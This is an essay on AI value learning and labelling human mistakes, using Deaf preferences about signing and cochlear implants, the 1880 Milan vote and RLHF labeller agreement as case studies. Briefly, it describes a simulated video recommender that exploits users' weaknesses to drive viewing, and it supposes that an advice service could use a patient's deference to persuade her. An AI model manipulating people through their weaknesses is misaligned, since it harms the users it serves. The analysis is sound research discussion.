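One commenter on the post suggested assuming only that people learn from experience. If a small child chooses a cricket over a cupcake and cries, but after many meals reliably chooses the cupcake and smiles, an observer can infer that she prefers the cupcake. This modest assumption works well for repeated choices with quick results. It is poorly suited to implants, because few people choose one more than once and the benefit takes years to appear.

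Looking inside the person's head may help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in a hand that she will probably win. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have guessed from his confidence that his cards are better. She makes the same move either way, but if she were a computer program, its code would show which calculation led to it. That works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such labels. Even if a brain scan could somehow show a Deaf woman consulting her loyalty to her friends, it would not show whether that loyalty was a bias or one of her values.

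### Assuming particular biases

Researchers still infer preferences from behaviour by adding assumptions. Evans and colleagues specified in advance how people go wrong. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

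In one test by Evans and colleagues, a person chooses lunch three times. She goes to a doughnut shop twice, and once takes a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop and ends at a vegetarian café. A model that doesn't allow for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café and sometimes gives in to temptation. Of 50 people shown the same choices, 54 per cent agreed that this was the explanation.

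This is an improvement, but it relies on three kinds of assumption. The researchers chose which biases to include, gave them a mathematical form, and used other people's judgements as the test of success. They wanted to find an alternative to this test. The method also works best when a person's choices conflict, as they do here. A Deaf woman who says in January that she will decline an implant and then declines it in June provides much less evidence for the method to use.

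For implants, the approach is most promising for handling false beliefs. The woman may think that implants still work as badly as the first ones did, and an audiologist could correct this and see whether she changes her mind. Community habit is harder to handle, because the programmer has to decide whether to write it into the planner as a bias or into the reward function as a value, which is the decision the program was supposed to make.

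*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a known bias can make a person's choice more informative. In one example, a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the prizes near it are worth, so an observer can't tell from her path which prize she prefers. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the bigger prize. By the same logic, a Deaf woman who overestimated what an implant could do and still declined it would give stronger evidence that she valued being deaf than a well-informed woman would, but only if the observer knew about her over-optimism.

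### Learning the biases from data

A programmer who does not trust any list of biases might try to learn from data both what a person wants and how they plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted that this is impossible without assumptions and looked for weak ones. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues what they want from one who wants the opposite and plans against their own wants, so they also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

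They tested this on simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, over-confident, under-confident or prone to temptation. They used a neural network in place of the planner, then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values.

| Assumption about the simulated people | Average share of the available reward |
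|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Noisily rational | 80% |
| Same planner in every task, wishes known in some | 90% |
| Same planner in every task, close to rational | 86% |
| Same planner in every task, nothing more | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without a starting point near rationality, the program found values and biases that together predicted behaviour well, but the values were useless. The gains in the two rows above were also smaller than they look, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. For perfectly rational people, inference collected 98 per cent with an exact planner and about 87 per cent with the neural network. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

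Each assumption would be hard to defend in the case of the woman who declines an implant. She may follow her friends about clothes and films but make up her own mind about surgery, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Assuming that she is close to rational would settle the question in favour of the cultural view, since the simplest reading of ten refusals would then be that they reflect what she values. An oralist would reply that this assumes what he denies, namely that her refusals are close to rational.

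### Models that are slightly wrong

Any model of how people choose will be somewhat inaccurate, so it matters how much inaccuracy a value learner can tolerate. The computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proved that a learner that assumes perfect rationality can tolerate none, while one that assumes noisy rationality will still identify a person's best course of action as long as, in every situation, the option she is most likely to choose is the best one for her.

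In the implant example, that condition fails once habit adds more than 1 to the pull of declining. A woman who values hearing then usually declines the implant, and the learner infers the opposite of her preference. If habit added less than 1, she would accept more often than not, and the learner would be right about her. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can therefore allow for occasional mistakes but not for a mistake that a person usually makes, which is the kind that holders of the deficit view attribute to Deaf adults.

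In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how large the errors could be. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every way of behaving identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

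Discounting matters for implants because the burdens come before the benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman counts surgery and therapy as a burden of 3 and thinks hearing would be worth 1 a year for ten years. If each year counts for only 0.6 as much as the one before, the total benefit is about 2.5, and she declines. A value learner that assumed 0.9 instead would calculate a total of 6.5. To explain her refusal, it would have to infer that hearing was worth less than 0.46 a year to her, when in fact she was impatient. Her behaviour also cannot show whether such impatience is an error or just how she feels about time.

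*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a further problem, which remains even when the learner's model of how people choose is exactly right. Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, so a learner cannot be sure that the reward function it infers in one will predict behaviour in the other. A Deaf man might refuse today's implants because he would gain little from one, yet accept a treatment that gave him normal hearing. His wish to hear might also be weaker in a town where his neighbours signed.

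Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other sources of information and checking the inferred values carefully before relying on them. Checking a value like the wish to stay deaf requires a standard for the right answer, and the checker has to decide whether to take that standard from the Deaf man or from the people around him.

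## How rules for labelling mistakes would have judged Deaf preferences

That standard could come from the people around a Deaf man, because people judge one another's choices and often agree. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their errors. Armstrong proposed that this agreement between people could supply the assumption needed to tell them apart.

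### Agreement as evidence of error

Armstrong's favourite example is anchoring. In the experiment he retells in the blog post *Three anchorings*, people look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and then name the price they would pay. The digits influence the price. Almost everyone regards this as a bias, and nobody argues that people value paying sums close to numbers they have just seen.

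He then varies the story. If the seller is very rude, buyers offer less, and onlookers disagree about whether this is a bias, because rudeness does not change the chocolates but buyers may reasonably care about it. If the chocolates taste disgusting, buyers also offer less, and hardly anyone calls that a bias. Buyers behave in much the same way each time, lowering their offers because of one detail, but onlookers can still tell a bias from a preference.

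In another post, *humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong explains the agreement by saying that people use much the same mental processes to assess others as to assess themselves. He assumes only that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is "informative", meaning that it counts as evidence. A machine that has to label choices needs a more definite rule. The simplest is the shared-judgement rule, which counts a choice as a mistake if people widely agree that it is one.

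In the anchoring case, people who make the mistake usually agree that it is one, but a Deaf woman who prefers to sign does not agree that she is mistaken, and neither do most people who share her preference. Armstrong's explanation leads us to expect people's views of themselves to match other people's views of them. Where the two differ this much, his explanation gives us little reason to side with the other people.

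Armstrong and Mindermann also warned that judgements of rationality vary. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some of those people changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. A label therefore reflects the labeller's culture as well as the person labelled. Armstrong makes a similar point in *Normative assumptions*, a post on learning from people's answers. If some people make the statements and others mark which ones are biased, the machine is only using one group's biases to assess another's.

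### The rule at three dates

No pollster asked the public about these preferences in 1900 or 1990. The table is a reconstruction from what schools, professionals and lawmakers did.

| Preference | Around 1900 | Around 1990 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To sign | a mistake in much of Europe; no agreement in Scotland or the United States | not a mistake for adults; disputed as a way of teaching | not a mistake for adults; disputed for babies with implants |
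| To decline an implant | no such device | probably a mistake to most hearing people; Deaf organizations disagreed | not a mistake for an adult; often a mistake for a child |
| To want a deaf child | a mistake | a mistake | probably still a mistake to most people |

The label on signing changed, although adult signers wanted much the same thing throughout. Some of the change came from better evidence, which a good rule should respond to. But someone applying the rule in 1900 would have had no warning that the label was unreliable. Public judgement has since changed so much that in 2024 UNESCO recognized the Milan congress in its Memory of the World programme. *Recognition by UNESCO Memory of the World* (World Federation of the Deaf, 2024) links the listing to the historical suppression of sign languages.

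The labels on the other two preferences have changed less. They may still be wrong, but the history of signing does not show that they will change too.

The rule especially disadvantages small groups. By Bell's figures, there were about 1,500 hearing Americans for every deaf one. If every deaf person had approved of signing and every hearing person had thought it a mistake, 99.9 per cent of Americans would have agreed that it was a mistake. A programmer could fix this case by also requiring the people who hold a preference to agree that it is a mistake. But this would also protect the preferences of the women Nussbaum described who had learned to put up with violence.

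### What 160 votes to 4 were worth

The vote at Milan in 1880 looks like an ideal set of labels because the voters were nearly unanimous. Deaf History - Europe's *Milan 1880* reports that the first resolution passed by 160 to 4, which is 97.6 per cent agreement. This tally is not first-hand, and Gallaudet's account allows for six opponents, which would make the agreement 96 per cent.

The vote was about teaching, not about whether a deaf person who liked to sign was wrong about what she valued. A programmer who turned the vote into the label "preferring to sign is an error" would also have to assume that a preference is an error whenever teachers think something else would serve the person better.

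Even as evidence about teaching, the vote was much weaker than it looks. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors of variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0 the judges err independently, and at ρ = 1 they all make the same errors. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

If m independent judges would give an average with variance σ² ÷ m, the two panels are equally informative when

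m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 164 votes and ρ = 0.5, m is 164 ÷ 82.5, or about two. Inviting more members could not have raised m above 1 ÷ ρ, which is also two.

If the members had judged independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 156 would give odds of about 10⁵⁷ to one in favour of the resolution. Two independent votes in favour would give odds of only about five to one.

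The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody can estimate a correlation from one vote. At 0.1 the 164 votes would count as about nine and a half independent votes, and at 0.9 as barely more than one. But the organizers had packed the congress, so its members had plenty of reasons to make the same mistake. BDHS counts nine oralists among the twelve speakers, and Gallaudet thought supporters of pure oralism took up nine-tenths of the debate on methods.

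Correlations of this size occur among judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on questions that 100 people had already answered, and took the people's majority answer as correct. On the main set of questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the statistician Leslie Kish's formula the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, while nine independent judges of similar skill would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

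The formula also overrates the average if the judges share a false belief. It measures how much random error remains in the average, and a belief that everyone holds does not average out. If most members thought, like Tarra, that signs conveyed only coarse physical images, adding a thousand more such members would not have made the average more accurate.

One could also treat the delegates as a parliament instead of a source of evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes people who supply evidence from people who have authority because they represent a community, as a randomly chosen "mini-legislature" might. Correlated votes would then be no defect, since members of a parliament may vote together. But the delegates would have had to represent the people affected, and only a handful of the delegates were deaf. If votes had been weighted by number of pupils, the five Americans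 would have outweighed everyone else and, by Gallaudet's account of how they voted, defeated the resolution, but the votes would still have belonged to teachers.

### Rival rules

Armstrong and others have suggested different sources for the standard. The table, again a reconstruction, applies seven rules to four cases. The 1990 case concerns a woman born deaf, and the first 2026 case concerns hearing parents who refuse an implant for their deaf baby and do not arrange for her to see sign language.

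| Rule | Signing, 1900 | Adult declines an implant, 1990 | Parents refuse an implant and do not sign, 2026 | Wanting a deaf child, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared judgement | mistake in much of Europe | probably a mistake | mistake | probably a mistake |
| Expert judgement | mistake, with dissent | reasonable | mistake | experts divided |
| The chooser's regret | not a mistake | too early to tell | comes too late for the child | rarely available |
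| The informed chooser | not a mistake | usually not a mistake | mistake for most parents | no single answer |
| People who have lived both ways | not a mistake | few such people | few such people | most have no preference |
| Refuted facts discarded | no label left | no label left | mistake | dispute remains |
| Lasting uncertainty | leave it to her | leave it to her | waiting does harm | leave it to the parents |

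### Experts

Experts are most useful for predicting what will happen. In 1990 an audiologist could have told a woman deaf from birth that an implant would probably not let her follow speech, which she could not have learned from a poll of the public.

The first problem is deciding who the experts are. At the Milan congress, the experts were hearing teachers, chosen mostly by other oralists. Illingworth, who had run a school that forbade signing in class, was also an expert, and by 1903 he thought the policy cruel. Deaf teachers had seen more of the results than anyone else, but schools were getting rid of them.

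Experts' measurements can also depend on their aims. *Is speech enough?*, a systematic review of how researchers assess young deaf children's language, argues that most medical professionals want to move deaf children towards hearing standards, and that assessment therefore favours what a child can say aloud. A three-year-old with 300 signs and ten spoken words could score as severely delayed on a spoken test. The score would be a correct measure of her speech, but a machine that treated it as a measure of her language would adopt the professionals' aim as well.

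Today's experts do not offer a single label that such rules could copy. *The Ongoing Challenges of Hearing Loss* sets the medical and cultural views side by side. *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* recognizes that some signing adults regard their deafness as an identity. It tells audiologists to define success by each person's own communication goals, which in effect leaves the question of values to the adult. *Rethinking Cochlear Implants*, a paper on improving the devices, finds it understandable that deaf communities distrust hearing authorities who claim to know what is best for them, but stresses that sign languages give access to far fewer people than the major spoken languages do.

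### Regret and second thoughts

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* considers treating people's feelings of regret as accurate information about what they value. In his example, a person receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Her words alone do not show that she prefers the sword, because she might just like saying them. If we assume that regret is accurate, then she does prefer it, but we still cannot rule out that she is hopelessly irrational and wanted to lie about the sword but failed.

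A rule that counts a choice as a mistake if the person later regrets it would have favoured signers in 1900. Many oral pupils later learned to sign, so they could compare the two. The Milan Congress's sixth resolution cited "numerous inquiries" among people who had left school long before, but it reported only how well they spoke and read lips. Nobody seems to have asked whether they wished their teachers had signed.

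The rule works badly for a choice that people make once. A woman who declines an implant never finds out what she missed, so her lack of regret is weak evidence. People who think she has adapted to deafness will expect her to have no regrets. Armstrong points out that what people say also depends on who is listening, and gives the example of thanking a beloved relative for a present. A Deaf man with an implant may hide disappointment from his surgeon, or satisfaction from his friends at the Deaf club. One commenter on Armstrong's post adds that we would learn nothing from the regrets of a person who regretted every choice.

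It may be better to ask what someone would choose if she knew more. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, list assumptions that a value learner might need, including one about how to improve a person's preferences in a way she would want, such as by removing her unconscious prejudices and fears. Correcting false beliefs in this way is clearly right. If a woman declines a cochlear implant because she thinks implants still have a single electrode, someone should correct her and ask again.

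The rule is harder to apply to fears. A Deaf woman's relatives may say that she is afraid of change, while she says that she loves her life. Removing the "fear" would then mean removing what she values. A leaflet can also give her facts about devices, but not knowledge of what hearing is like. If she can be fully informed only by being given hearing, the rule cannot guide the decision to give it to her.

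A machine that tries to correct people's errors must learn what those errors are, and Gorman and Armstrong show why this is risky. They simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Some features of a video matched what the user really wanted, while others, such as cliff-hangers, exploited the user's weaknesses. When the system had information on both and was designed only to get videos watched to the end, users finished about 77 per cent of them but were worse off than if they had done something else. When it always picked the video the user would prefer, users finished only 46 per cent but were better off. An advice service that earned money from each cochlear implant could similarly learn that a patient defers to doctors, and use this to persuade her.

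### People who have lived both ways

This rule works best for the preference for signing, because many people, such as oral school leavers who joined deaf clubs, have lived both with and without signs. Illingworth reported that few pupils taught by speech alone relied on it after leaving school. This is evidence of what such people chose, although poor speech left some of them little choice.

Almost nobody is well placed to judge implants, since that would require having had both a full signing life and good hearing from infancy. Hearing children of deaf parents can help judge the wish for a deaf child, because they know what it is like to be the hearing child such parents might have instead. Most of those surveyed had no preference, though people who answer such surveys probably care more about the subject than others do.

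### Discarding labels that rest on refuted facts

A programmer could ask labellers for their reasons and discard any label whose factual basis no longer holds. This rule would discard much of the Milan vote. Stokoe's work refuted the claim that signs cannot carry precise ideas. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* reports that there is limited evidence that signing hinders speech, and adds that clinicians can mistake the effects of language deprivation on the brain for effects of signing.

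Hull's argument would remain, because signers can still talk directly with far fewer people. Labellers usually have several reasons, and discarding one does not show what they would have concluded from the rest. Removing the label "mistake" also doesn't add the label "value", so the machine is left without an answer.

The other weakness is timing, since Stokoe published eighty years after Milan. A stricter version, giving little weight to labels that rest on untested claims, would have worked in 1880, because neither side at Milan had tested its claims by comparing similar children. But it would also have discounted Gallaudet's view. In 1991 it would have discounted both the surgeons' hopes for implanted children and the National Association of the Deaf's prediction that those children would grow up to rely on signing.

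### Staying uncertain

A machine does not have to label every preference. It could keep a probability for each explanation and weigh the harm of overriding a real value against the harm of leaving an error alone. Suppose it began in 1880 with even odds that signing was an error and took the vote as direct evidence, which would be wrong because the resolution concerned teaching. If the vote raised the odds of error to five to one, the machine should interfere only if overriding a real value would be less than five times as bad as leaving an error alone. Taking away someone's main language could easily be worse than that. If the vote raised the odds to 10⁵⁷ to one, the machine would interfere whatever the harm.

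Some disagreements may never end, because there may be more than one good way to live. On Sparrow's communitarian view, a Deaf mother and a hearing mother can rank the same two lives in opposite orders without either being mistaken. A machine built on this view would help each mother according to her own values.

This approach is attractive for an adult's own choices, since she can change her mind and waiting does little harm. It is much worse for a baby, because the best years for learning a language pass during the wait. The approach also needs a limit, or any harmful custom would count as one more way to live.

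### When the choice is for a child

The tests of regret, informed choice and deference all concern the person who chooses, but a deaf baby's parents choose for someone else. Hearing parents in the 1950s who sent a daughter to an oral school may have been sincere and never regretted it. If she left school without a full language, their satisfaction is not evidence that the choice was good for her. Nor is the satisfaction of parents today who refuse an implant and do not sign evidence that their choice is good for their child. The same is true of Deaf parents, although a Deaf couple who sign fluently give their child the language she needs.

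A preference can reflect what parents truly value and still be a bad guide to what they should do. Machines that help families need to assess both whether the preference is sincere and how acting on it will affect the child. Experts judge those effects better than parents do, because the evidence on learning a first language late is strong, but that evidence does not show whether parents should want their child to hear.

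### Means and ends

Evidence can correct people's mistakes about what an action will lead to much more readily than it can settle their disagreements about whether the result is worth having.

| Preference | Possible errors about means | Disagreements about ends |
|---|---|---|
| To sign | thinking that signs cannot express abstract ideas, or that signing in class will by itself produce good readers | whether ease among signers matters more than direct conversation with most people |
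| To decline an implant | thinking that today's devices work like those of 1984, or that they restore normal hearing | whether partial hearing is worth the surgery and years of therapy |
| To want a deaf child | thinking that a hearing child of signing parents will not learn to sign | whether sharing deafness with a child is worth the options that hearing would give her |

Both the Deaf people who hold these preferences and the hearing people who oppose them make errors. A simple check is to correct the error and see whether the preference changes. If a Deaf couple learn that a hearing daughter would sign as well as they do, and they no longer mind whether she can hear, their wish was about language. If they still hope for a deaf daughter, her being deaf matters to them apart from language, and more facts about signing will not settle the matter.

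Factual claims and value judgments often appear in the same sentence. The first Milan resolution praised speech for "restoring deaf-mutes to social life". This sounds like a prediction, but it assumes that only life among hearing people counts, since deaf people who met at clubs already had a social life. A model trained on such sentences could learn to treat the value judgment as a fact.

### Picking the rule that hindsight favours

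Nearly everyone now thinks that the oralists were wrong to suppress signing, but a rule chosen because it would have protected signing is fitted to only one case. "Trust the minority" would have protected signing in 1880. In 1991, following the same rule would have meant supporting the National Association of the Deaf's request that hospitals stop giving cochlear implants to children who had lost their hearing early, although many such children have since learned to understand speech.

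"Trust the chooser" also seems to judge signing well and Nussbaum's cases badly. A fairer test would fix the rule first, then apply it to many disputes, including some where the majority was right and some that remain open. The examiner would still have to decide which verdicts were right. Later evidence can settle this for factual errors, but for ends the examiner would have to rely on some view of what people ought to value, so a good score would mainly show that the rule agrees with that view.

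### What language models learn about deafness

Developers of language models already use people's judgements as labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose labellers for an early system, partly for how well they agreed on flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. Of the labellers whose backgrounds the paper gives, 52.6 per cent were Southeast Asian and 31.6 per cent white. The list of protected groups included physical or mental disability but not language, so it covered Deaf people only as disabled people.

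Choosing labellers who agree with each other makes the labels more consistent, but it may also remove the people whose errors would have been independent. The Milan organizers similarly chose participants for agreement, though for worse reasons.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not reflect real opinions because people rate things they have never thought about. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Most people have probably never thought about whether it is acceptable for a Deaf couple to hope for a deaf child, so their ratings would be doubtful even if they all agreed.

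Replacing people with models does not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

The people who build these systems may not notice mistakes about deafness. *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI* surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that only 31 per cent answered every terminology question correctly. Some thought "hearing impaired" was an appropriate term, and 60 per cent answered incorrectly when asked whether most deaf signers are bilingual.

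Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) ran the largest test of models' answers, *AccessEval*. They put 234 ordinary questions to 21 models, then asked versions that mentioned one of nine kinds of disability. Hearing impairment produced the largest shift in tone, with 67 per cent of its pairs scoring worse. A pair counted as worse if the score fell by at least 5 per cent, so the figure shows how often the tone worsened, not by how much. If the scores varied only by chance, a little under half the pairs would still count as worse. Across all the disabilities, most models scored worse on 50 to 60 per cent of pairs on the two measures of tone, so the average effect was modest.

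The mistakes in content are easier to interpret. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggested text-to-speech software and Braille for people with hearing impairments, and often left out captions and sign language interpreters. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, since the strongest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's.

Other studies cover disability more widely. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared AI ratings of 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people with those of 190 participants, and found that the models underestimated how toxic the comments were to disabled raters. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reviews work in which some models treated disability as a condition to fix. It also describes an experiment in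 which ChatGPT added excessive praise to a CV that mentioned disability while playing down the candidate's experience. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) calls such praise overcompensation and attributes it to a model's attempt to avoid negative bias.

A model that praises every disabled person is no better at telling values from errors than one that pities them. *DisaBench* (2026) notes that recognizing pity, stereotyping and harmful advice takes expertise because they are subtle, and that communities differ even on how they want to be described. Its raters therefore judge harm by a community's own norms. None of these studies set out to test how models classify the three Deaf preferences. A useful test would vary one detail at a time, such as whether a person declines the implant for herself or for a baby, and whether the baby will see sign language at home, and check whether the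 model's answer changes for the right reason.
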